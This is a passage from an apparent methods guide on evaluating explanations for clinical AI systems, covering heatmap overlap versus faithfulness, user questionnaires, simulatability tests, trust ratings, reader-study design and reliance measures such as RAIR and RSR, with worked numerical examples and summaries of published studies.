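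Saporta and colleagues blurred the heatmaps from some methods before calculating IoU and tuned the amount of blur on a separate set of images. This is reasonable in a study of how well heatmaps locate disease, but it can improve the overlap with expert annotations without making the explanation more faithful. Wienholt and colleagues also distinguish overlap from faithfulness. They consider an explanation method poor if it outlines the fluid around a lung perfectly but the model based its output on something else.

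A low score for agreement with expert annotations doesn't show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. This is less of a problem for a design like MedicalPatchNet, whose output is the average of the scores for the squares of the image. If a square outside the lungs has a high score, it did raise the output, so the fault is in the model.

An implausible highlight can warn of a problem if someone investigates it, but this is a convincing defense of plausibility metrics only when the evaluator looks at individual scans. Suppose the model relies on the corner label in 60 of 1,000 X-rays, where its heatmaps have an IoU of 0, and the heatmaps for the other 940 have an average IoU of 0.40. The overall average is 0.376, which is unlikely to raise concern. An evaluator who pulls out the scans with no overlap would easily notice that 60 heatmaps highlight the same corner.

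The evaluator can then cover the label and run the model again. If the predicted probability of pneumonia falls sharply, the heatmap was right and the developer needs to fix the model, for instance by removing the labels from the training images. If the output barely changes, the attribution method is more likely to be at fault.

High plausibility can't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may be inside the annotated area. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the same side of the chest. A model that recognises the tube instead of the collapsed lung could produce heatmaps that overlap well with the radiologists' outlines, but it would be useless for patients who have not yet been treated.

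### Overlap and faithfulness in a pathology study

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) measured both properties on the same task, using three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The networks processed patches of microscope slides, each 96 by 96 pixels. The IoU scores compare heatmaps with pathologists' annotations on 2,847 patches. For the AOPC scores, software replaced the deleted pixels with the image's average value.

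| Method | IoU, best network | AOPC, average of three networks | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ was the most plausible method and SHAP the most faithful, so anyone choosing by overlap alone would have missed the most faithful method. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine use and SHAP for uncertain patches. Speed is a good reason for this division, because a slide has at least 10,000 patches, which SHAP would take about 39 hours to explain and Grad-CAM++ ten minutes.

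The methods ranked in the same order by IoU at three thresholds, but their scores changed a lot. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.56 at the loosest threshold and 0.44 at the strictest. Stricter thresholds lowered the scores here, unlike in the first step of the worked example, probably because the tumour often fills much of the patch and a strict threshold leaves part of it out.

The size of Grad-CAM++'s lead is uncertain. The paper reports that its advantage over SHAP was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the confidence intervals are far apart (0.515 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.453 to 0.467 for SHAP). With so many patches, these results are very hard to reconcile. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because patches from the same patient resemble one another.

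The paper also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and its IoU, and suggests that better models produce better-placed explanations. But the 15 average IoU scores it publishes give a correlation of only 0.50 and come from three networks. This is weak evidence that improving a model will improve its heatmaps.

The dataset labels a patch as positive only if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour, but the annotated tumour can cover the whole patch. When it does, a heatmap that correctly highlights only the centre gets an IoU of 0.11, while one that highlights everything gets a perfect 1. Evaluators should therefore always report the score for highlighting the entire image. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether 0.52 is good. The study also did not measure whether pathologists would trust the better-placed heatmaps more, which only a study with users can do.

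### The FDA researchers' synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues avoided disagreement between experts by testing their framework on 150 synthetic mammograms. Half contained one lesion, and because software had generated the images, the researchers knew exactly where it was. They trained a network to detect lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres and tested it on 5-millimetre lesions, so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two attribution methods. Eigen CAM maps the main patterns of activity inside the network, and Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the output.

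| Criterion | What the researchers changed or compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Radiation dose and rotation | Heatmaps fluctuated noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Heatmap against the lesion's known position | Ablation CAM scored significantly higher |
| Faithfulness | Random weights; masking of the brightest region | Both methods' heatmaps changed, but masking reduced accuracy only for Ablation CAM |

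Lago and colleagues think Eigen CAM did worse on plausibility because it captures broad patterns across the image and can miss a small lesion. Ablation CAM looks like the better choice for this detector, but the study had no pass marks and involved no clinicians, so it doesn't show that either method is good enough to use.

Synthetic images also leave out much of what makes plausibility difficult to measure. Real lesions vary in size and have unclear edges, and real breasts may have scars or implants. Experts would disagree about some outlines, which would lower the highest score a hospital could expect. Most importantly, simulated mammograms probably contain few shortcuts, such as scanner labels, for a model to learn. Ablation CAM scored best on both plausibility and faithfulness, but the two are most likely to conflict when a model has learned a shortcut.

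## Asking clinicians about explanations and testing their understanding

A nurse can misread an explanation even if it is faithful, stable and medically sensible. For example, she might take "+12" beside lactate to mean that the patient's lactate has risen by 12. If the hospital then asks her how clear the explanation is, she may well give it five out of five, because people who have misunderstood something usually don't know it. Questionnaires are still worth using, since staff probably won't read an explanation they dislike, but the evaluator also needs to test users' understanding with questions they can get wrong.

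### The main questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Answers and score | Validated with clinicians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Whether the explanation seems clear, detailed, complete and useful | Eight statements rated 1 to 5, averaged | Not when it was developed |
| System Causability Scale | Whether the explanation helps the user understand causes and fits what they know | Ten statements rated 1 to 5, total divided by 50 | No, its developers only illustrated it on a heart-risk calculator |
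| Trust in automation scale | Whether the system seems dependable or harmful | Twelve statements rated 1 to 7, averaged after reversing the negative ones | No, its developers worked with students |
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Whether the whole system is easy to use | Ten statements rated 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 100 | Clinicians often fill it in, but it is a general scale |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the task was | Six ratings from 0 to 100, averaged | Yes, with intensive care nurses |

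Validating a questionnaire means showing that it measures what it is supposed to measure, for example by showing that people answer consistently and that a system known to be worse scores lower. The two scales designed specifically for explanations seem to have the least such evidence from clinicians.

The SUS alternates favourable and unfavourable statements. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, includes "I found the system unnecessarily complex" and "I thought the system was easy to use". The score is

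SUS = 2.5 × [ Σ (favourable answer − 1) + Σ (5 − unfavourable answer) ]

Suppose a nurse gives a 4 to all five favourable statements, a 2 to four of the unfavourable ones and a 3 to the last. The favourable statements contribute 15 and the unfavourable ones 14, so her score is 2.5 × 29 = 72.5. This is not a percentage, but it is slightly above the average of about 68 across many kinds of product.

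All ten statements in the System Causability Scale are favourable, so a doctor who ticks "strongly agree" ten times without reading gives the explanation a perfect score of 1. The same answers on the SUS would give 50. The lowest possible causability score is 0.2, not 0, because every answer counts for at least one point.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe causability as the degree to which an explanation supports causal understanding in a human expert. This is an awkward measure for an attribution method, which explains the model's score rather than the disease. A nurse who wrongly concludes from the method's list of factors that lactate is making her patient ill would probably still agree that the list helped her understand causes.

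The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has a similar problem with completeness. A nurse can say whether a list seems complete, but she can't tell what else the model used. The fake list that shows the same three signs beside every high score could therefore get a good rating on this scale.

NASA-TLX asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed. The six ratings can be averaged into one score. If an explanation raises time pressure from 60 to 80 and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 3.3 points, so a hospital testing software for a busy ward should report time pressure separately. The original version also lets users weight the ratings by how much each mattered to the task.

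The SUS and NASA-TLX don't isolate the effect of an explanation, so the evaluator has to compare scores for the same software with and without it. When comparing two explanation methods, the evaluator should also keep the format the same. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method, among medical students and members of the public. Participants felt that they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But once the researchers took format into account, only the text version of Occlusion-1 beat the SHAP charts. The participants seem to have preferred text to charts, so the result is weak evidence about either method.

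### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well a user can predict the model's output. The evaluator gives users new cases, asks what the software will output for each, and calculates

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

This test has right answers, and the evaluator can get them by running the model.

The choice of cases matters a lot, because nurses can often predict what a sensible model will do from medical knowledge alone. Suppose the evaluator asks nurses whether the sepsis software will raise an alert for each of 30 patients. For 20 patients the model behaves as a clinician would expect, but for the other 10 it relies on the time of the blood test.

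| Average number predicted correctly | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients (20) | 18 | 18 |
| Patients where the model uses the shortcut (10) | 2 | 7 |
| **All patients (30)** | **20 (67%)** | **25 (83%)** |

The gain is 17 percentage points, all of it from the unusual patients, so a test with only ordinary patients would have shown no gain. Alerts and non-alerts should also be about equally common in the test. If 90 percent of the patients trigger no alert, someone who always answers "no alert" will be right 90 percent of the time.

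Showing explanations while clinicians predict the model's output can give the answer away. The surgical patient's contributions and the base value add up to her score (8 + 12 + 8 + 5 + 2 − 3 = 32), so anyone who sees the list can work out the output by adding. In a better design, two groups first study the same patients with the model's outputs, and one group also sees the explanations. Both groups then predict the outputs for new patients without seeing any explanations. The group without explanations needs the same practice because people also learn from seeing outputs.

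Another version asks how the score would differ if a measurement changed. The evaluator shows nurses the surgical patient's record, score and list, and asks what the score would be with a normal lactate. Many nurses would subtract lactate's 12 points from 32 and answer 20 percent. The correct answer is 17 percent, because a SHAP contribution is an average over many orderings, not the amount the score falls when one measurement becomes normal. A satisfaction scale would not detect this error, which comes from reading the list in the most natural way and is a good reason to change how the software presents it.

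An explanation with good simulatability isn't necessarily useful. A nurse at the bedside doesn't need to predict a score already on her screen, and she may be able to predict the software's output without knowing when it is wrong.

### What interviews and think-aloud sessions catch

A questionnaire can't reveal a problem that its designers didn't think to ask about. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team building an AI system for use with infants. The developers assumed that clinicians would need explanations from methods such as SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. Field tests and observation showed that clinicians instead gained confidence from a graph of the model's outputs over five-second windows, which they could compare with their own judgement. A survey asking them to rate SHAP against Grad-CAM would have shown which one they rated higher, but not that they needed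 neither.

The team concluded that the graph was the most effective way to create trust and support decisions. That may be right for this product, but the graph shows the model's output at each moment, not what the output was based on, so an auditor would still need a faithful explanation.

In a think-aloud session, a clinician says what she is thinking as she works through a case, and the evaluator notes what she reads, skips or misunderstands. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this kind by Naiseh and others, who also interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about prescribing in cancer care. Some participants skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, didn't want the delay, or found them redundant, complicated or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them or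 looked only for confirmation of what they already thought. All of these participants could still have filled in a satisfaction scale, so their ratings alone might not have revealed these problems.

Users' opinions can also change with practice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. One participant didn't understand the AI advice at first but got used to it, and another felt a little more confident by the third use. A questionnaire after the first session may therefore mostly measure unfamiliarity.

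Interviews can also show why someone likes an explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor said that one method made more sense because "it fits with my ground truth". A rating scale would have recorded only approval, but the doctor was judging the explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. A senior nurse in the same study thought junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, and found that the clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures.

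The main weakness of these methods is that they don't show how common a problem is. Talking aloud also slows people down, so the evaluator shouldn't take timings from the same session. A nurse who knows someone is watching may read a list she would normally skip. Two people should classify the transcripts independently, since they may often disagree about whether a remark shows misunderstanding or just impatience.

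### How strong the evidence from users is

Most user studies of clinical explanations are small. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found an average of 34.5 participants in the 82 studies they collected in May 2024. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, so the median for this group was less than half the overall average. Only six of those 21 reported the sample size as a limitation.

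Small studies, such as one with 16 people, work well for finding faults in explanations but not for ranking them. Suppose the simulatability gain varies between nurses with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 16 nurses, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 8 points either side of the average, so an observed gain of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Halving that margin takes about 64 nurses. But if one nurse in five misreads "+12", ten think-aloud sessions have an 89 percent chance of including at least one nurse who does.

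*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) asked 14 clinicians in Bangladesh which type of explanation they preferred for each of three cases. They favoured combined explanations over single methods (p < 0.001). The paper used a chi-square test, which assumes that every answer is independent. If the researchers counted each clinician's three answers separately, the test overstates the strength of the evidence from this small sample. The sample also included only clinicians with less than five years of experience.

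That matters because experience can change the result in either direction. Four of the studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed examined how experience affects performance, and their results conflicted. In one, the most experienced people gained most from explanations and the least experienced lost most. Another found no significant difference between groups.

Counting the studies that the review lists under each property shows what researchers choose to measure.

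| Property | Studies out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Trust | 29 |
| Usefulness, as a rule in the user's opinion | 27 |
| Relevance to the task | 25 |
| Whether the explanation contains what the user expected | 25 |
| Understanding of the model's behaviour | 24 |
| Performance at the task | 23 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 22 |
| Reliance (willingness to hand over control) | 2 |

Most of these are opinions, and the quantitative studies relied heavily on questions with fixed answers. Fewer than a third of the studies measured how well people did the task. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of what clinicians like than of what they understand, and very little evidence of how explanations change their reliance on AI.

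### Physicians and patients want different things

Only three of the 82 studies tested how people with a particular health condition interacted with explanations. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar (2025), in *Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data*, also found that researchers had paid too little attention to patients.

The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which physicians and "patient proxies" responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This fits Mattioli and Pelillo's argument that physicians need causal detail to justify an intervention, while patients need an everyday-language explanation that connects their symptoms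 to understandable causes.

Proxies stand in for patients, and someone who imagines having a disease may want different information from someone who has it. Satisfaction is also an especially risky measure for counterfactuals. A man told that his risk score would fall from 20 to 14 percent if he lost eight kilos may like that explanation because he mistakes it for medical advice. A hospital should ask patients to say in their own words what they take the explanation to mean before it asks whether they are satisfied.

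### Why trust ratings don't measure quality

Trust is the property researchers measure most often and probably the easiest to misinterpret. Suppose nurses rate their trust in each sepsis score from 1 to 5, and the hospital then adds the list of factors.

| Average trust | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| When the score is right | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| When the score is wrong | 3.4 | 4.1 |

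Trust has risen by 0.7, but the nurses are no better at telling right scores from wrong ones, and they now trust the wrong ones more. A vendor could still present the rise as a success. The evaluator should look for a wider gap between the two rows rather than a higher average.

Some clinicians trust wrong outputs that come with explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box around the abnormality combined with a written report over the other formats. When shown false diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them across all the formats tested.

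Clinicians don't necessarily name explanations as their main reason for trusting a system. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 healthcare professionals and interviewed six, and found that clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. But what people say would earn their trust may differ from what raises their trust ratings.

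Surveys about explanations in general have the same weakness. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79 percent of acute care staff agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, and 47 percent agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the two statements are about different things, so the gap can't show that.

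It isn't clear that explanations reliably raise clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on trust. Five reported an increase, three found no significant effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some of the five positive results are weak. In one, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust them, but this is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may also find it easier to understand. Another positive study didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

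In two of the ten studies, clinicians' trust or confidence didn't match the quality of their decisions. Naiseh and others found that 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. Gaube and others showed chest X-rays with and without annotations to physicians who were not radiologists. The annotations improved their diagnostic accuracy but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in the diagnosis. An evaluator who relied on ratings alone might have wrongly concluded that the explanations helped in the first study but not in the second.

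A trust rating also doesn't record what a clinician does with the advice, so it is better to measure both the trust and the decision. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 68 professionals, 59 of them nurses, to judge AI recommendations for 21 written cases. For each case, they measured trust with three questions and recorded whether the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation.

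## Measuring how explanations change clinicians' decisions

A nurse who accepts the sepsis software's advice to call a doctor might have called one anyway, so counting accepted recommendations can't show whether an explanation changed her decision. Evaluators usually test this with a reader study, in which clinicians assess a fixed set of cases under different conditions. The evaluators score the clinicians' decisions against a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth about each case, such as a biopsy result.

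### Isolating the explanation

Many reader studies only compare clinicians with and without the software, so they measure the combined effect of the AI's output and its explanation. For example, in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), nine doctors read brain scans from 296 patients with and without an AI that gave the probability of bleeding and its likely location. The doctors were more accurate with the AI, but the probability alone might have helped them just as much.

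A study needs three conditions to isolate the effect of an explanation: no AI, the AI's output alone, and the output with the explanation. The effect is the difference between the last two. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, in which 125 doctors and trainees assessed the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions.

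| Safeguard | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Three conditions | The explanation gets credit for the effect of the output |
| A decision before the advice | Clinicians who already agreed with the AI seem to have followed it |
| Planted AI errors | Accepting everything looks like good judgement |
| Random order | Practice or tiredness looks like an effect of the explanation |
| Washout periods | Clinicians remember the case from last time |
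| Analysis that treats readers and cases as samples | A few unusual clinicians or scans decide the result |

Studies now routinely record a participant's decision before showing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 20 of them did this. But hospital software usually shows its advice immediately. Having to commit to an answer first may make a nurse think harder than she normally would, so the study could underestimate how often she follows wrong advice. The timings are also unrealistic, because she considers every patient twice.

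Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, avoided this by using answers from an earlier session without AI. Their ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. With this approach, however, a clinician whose answers vary from day to day can appear to have been influenced by the AI. Whichever approach evaluators choose, they should also give clinicians in the no-AI condition a second look at each case, since some people correct themselves without advice.

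Planted errors are cases in which the evaluator knows the AI is wrong. Selecting cases the model got wrong is better than falsifying its output, because there is no genuine explanation for an output the model didn't produce. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was 86 percent accurate. They selected the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them.

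The order of the conditions matters because people improve with practice. Nicolson and colleagues always showed explanations last, and they acknowledge that some participants may have been more confident in the last stage only because it was their third time doing the task. A Latin square solves this by putting each condition in each position equally often.

| Group of clinicians | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
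|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | Output | Output and explanation |
| B | Output | Output and explanation | No AI |
| C | Output and explanation | No AI | Output |

The evaluator randomly assigns clinicians to the groups and shuffles the cases within each session. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology, recommends a washout of at least four weeks between sessions. Nicolson and colleagues required only 24 hours.

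A washout can make clinicians forget cases, but not how the model behaves. A nurse who learned from the explanations that the sepsis model relies on the time of the blood test will probably still know this a month later, when she sees only the score. The evaluator can prevent this by assigning different clinicians to each condition, but that takes many more clinicians. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives an example in which comparing two types of scan this way took 20 readers instead of eight, with about the same number of cases.

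### Accuracy, time and confidence

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that match the reference standard. The evaluator should also report sensitivity (the share of sick patients clinicians identify) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear), because an explanation can raise one and lower the other.

Decision time is measured from when the case appears to the final decision, and clinicians must do the same work in every condition for the times to be comparable. Nicolson and colleagues couldn't compare times in the first stage, which had no AI, with those in the other two stages because they had asked participants for more information in the first.

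Confidence is well calibrated if clinicians who say they are 80 percent sure are right 80 percent of the time. The evaluator groups the decisions by stated confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of decisions in the group) × | accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group |

Suppose a doctor is 90 percent sure on 50 cases and gets 40 right (80 percent), and is 70 percent sure on another 50 and gets 38 right (76 percent). Her confidence is off by 10 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second, so her calibration error is the average, 8 points. If an explanation makes her 95 percent sure on the first 50 without making her more accurate, the error rises to 10.5 points.

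Explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 percent. A five-point rating can't be compared directly with accuracy, so evaluators who want to measure calibration should ask for confidence as a percentage.

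### Measuring reliance

How often clinicians follow the AI says little about how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. They could be right on every case, if they overrule only its errors, or on just one third of cases, if they overrule only its correct advice. The simplest improvement is to count the two kinds of mistake separately:

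over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

These rates still include cases in which the clinician had the same answer before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out and define two measures:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the clinician changes a wrong answer to follow right advice ÷ cases where she is first wrong and the AI is right

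relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the clinician keeps a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ cases where she is first right and the AI is wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it has the reverse, so either number is misleading without the other.

If the clinician gives a number instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can calculate the weight of advice:

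weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a nurse first puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20 percent, then sees the AI's estimate of 32 percent and changes hers to 29 percent, she has moved 9 of the 12 percentage points toward the AI's estimate. Her weight of advice is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. The evaluator has to leave out cases where the first estimate almost equals the AI's, because dividing by a tiny difference gives huge values.

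Weight of advice measures how far a clinician moves towards the model's estimate, whether or not the move makes her more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore propose calling reliance appropriate if the clinician moves towards a model that was more accurate than her first estimate, or doesn't move towards one that was less accurate. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but it can misclassify a good decision. For example, if a fetus is 30 weeks old and the clinician changes her estimate from 28 weeks to 30 after the model predicts 33, her decision counts as over-reliance even though her final answer is right. Studies should therefore report the average error alongside this measure.

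### An invented example with 100 cases

Suppose a clinician answers 100 yes-or-no cases, all the numbers being invented. The AI is right on 80.

| | Clinician first right | Clinician first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 58 | 22 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 8 |

The clinician is right on 70 cases before she sees any advice. The AI could correct her on 22 cases and mislead her on 12. We assume she never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it.

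| | Output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful corrections accepted | 11 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| **RAIR** | **0.50** | **0.77** |
| Wrong corrections resisted | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| **RSR** | **0.75** | **0.50** |
| Over-reliance, out of all wrong advice | 11 of 20 (55%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Under-reliance, out of all right advice | 11 of 80 (14%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| **Final decisions correct** | **58 + 11 + 9 = 78** | **58 + 17 + 6 = 81** |

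Explanations raise the clinician's accuracy by three points, but she also accepts six wrong corrections instead of three. The 55 percent over-reliance rate overstates how much the AI misled her, because in eight of the 11 over-reliance cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

With explanations, she also does better than the AI alone (80) and better than she does without it (70). Schemmer and colleagues use this as their criterion for appropriate reliance, but it seems too generous here because she accepts half of the wrong corrections.

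She may simply be following the AI more often. When she and the AI initially disagree, she switches to its answer in 14 of 34 cases without explanations and in 23 of 34 with them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this share the switch fraction. A similar trade-off occurs in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

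As with trust ratings, explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only if they widen the gap between how often people follow each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether they do. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against interpreting the gain as better error detection.

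Schemmer and colleagues were less cautious in interpreting their experiment, in which explanations raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39 while RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.69, which was not a significant change. They concluded that people weren't simply relying on the AI more often, because this would have reduced RSR significantly. But a small fall could easily have gone undetected, and the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

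### How the planted error rate can reverse the result

If the AI in the invented example is right on only 60 of the 100 cases and all of the clinician's rates stay the same, her first answer is right on 72.5 percent of the cases where the AI is right (43.5 of 60) and on 60 percent of those where it is wrong (24 of 40). On average, the AI could then correct her on 16.5 cases and mislead her on 24.

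output alone: 43.5 + (11/22 × 16.5) + (9/12 × 24) = 69.75 correct

output and explanation: 43.5 + (17/22 × 16.5) + (6/12 × 24) = 68.25 correct

The same explanations now make her less accurate. They lead to 7.5 more correct decisions for every 100 cases the AI gets right, and 15 fewer for every 100 it gets wrong, so they help only if the AI is right in more than two thirds of cases. An evaluator who planted errors in 5 percent of cases would report a gain of 6.4 percentage points, while one who planted them in 50 percent, as in the hotel review experiment, would report a loss of 3.75.

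The safest choice is the error rate the hospital expects in practice. If the AI is very accurate, that rate may produce too few errors to measure RSR. The evaluator can then add more errors, report RAIR and RSR separately, and recalculate the accuracy for several realistic error rates.

That calculation assumes that clinicians behave the same however often the AI is wrong, but someone who keeps catching mistakes will probably become more suspicious. Reliance also depends on what people know about the AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, people became less accurate after advice from an AI that was worse than they expected, but those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and did not lose accuracy. An evaluator who quotes the AI's usual accuracy and then plants extra errors would therefore encourage over-reliance.

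### Rare diseases

Breast cancer appears in well under 1 percent of screening mammograms, so a realistic set of 200 might contain one cancer or none. Reader studies therefore usually include a much higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic would see, which changes how people read the images.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancers made up about 1 percent of the total. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, they missed 12 percent. Some of this difference may be because the radiologists knew they were in a study during the laboratory session.

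A high share of sick patients can also distort the AI's measured effect. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) collected 758 screening mammograms, half from women with cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study with AI | 75% | 86% |

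The researchers used a threshold from an earlier study, which gave the AI the same specificity as the average radiologist in ordinary screening. The AI seems to have brought the study's readers closer to how they ordinarily behave. In a clinic where specificity is already 98 percent, the AI could raise it by at most 2 points, not 19. The comparison with the original screening is imperfect, because those radiologists also knew each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported.

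The size or even the direction of an effect measured in a study with a high share of cancers could differ in a clinic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* argues that its comparisons between conditions remain valid because every condition had the same high share of cancers. This is a common defence of such studies, but it only supports comparisons within the study.

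Researchers disagree about whether to tell readers how common the disease is in the test set. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists keeping them unaware as part of good design, while *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told its readers that about half the cases were malignant, to limit distortion from an undisclosed mix. Telling readers gives them all the same expectation, but not necessarily a realistic one. In the two chest X-ray experiments in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, half the images were abnormal. Radiologists spent 17 to 18 seconds on each normal image when they expected 73 percent of the images to be abnormal, and 8 to 10 seconds when they expected 30 percent. An unrealistic mix can therefore distort measurements of time as well as accuracy.

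Some figures need recalculating for how common the disease is in a clinic before they are applied there. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, 84 percent of the women whom readers recalled with AI had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to about 5 percent if one woman in 100 had cancer.

### Attention and consequences

Participants who gain nothing from a correct answer may click "accept" to finish sooner. Researchers would then count this as reliance on the AI, even if the participants never read the explanation. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants an extra 12 cents for each correct decision, and Cohen and colleagues also tied pay to correct answers in the puzzle study.

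A flat bonus is a poor incentive for clinicians because they lose the same amount for missing a bleed as for ordering a needless scan. The bonus should reflect the relative harm of the two mistakes, which the hospital may already have decided when it set its pass mark. Payment can also make clinicians read explanations more closely than they would on a ward. A nurse with eight patients may look at none of the heatmaps that a paid doctor in a quiet room might examine, so a paid study mostly shows whether an explanation can help someone who reads it.

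Even well-paid participants know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes, and only a study during real care can remove this problem. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced radiologists recalled between 18.5 and 34 percent of cases when they had no limit, although the standard for first screening in Australia is 10 percent. The researchers suggest that knowing no woman would actually be recalled may have contributed, along with the lack of earlier images and an expectation of many cancers. Needless recalls had no consequences for the radiologists, so an explanation that prevents them could look more useful in this setting than in a clinic where needless recalls are rare.

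### How many clinicians and cases

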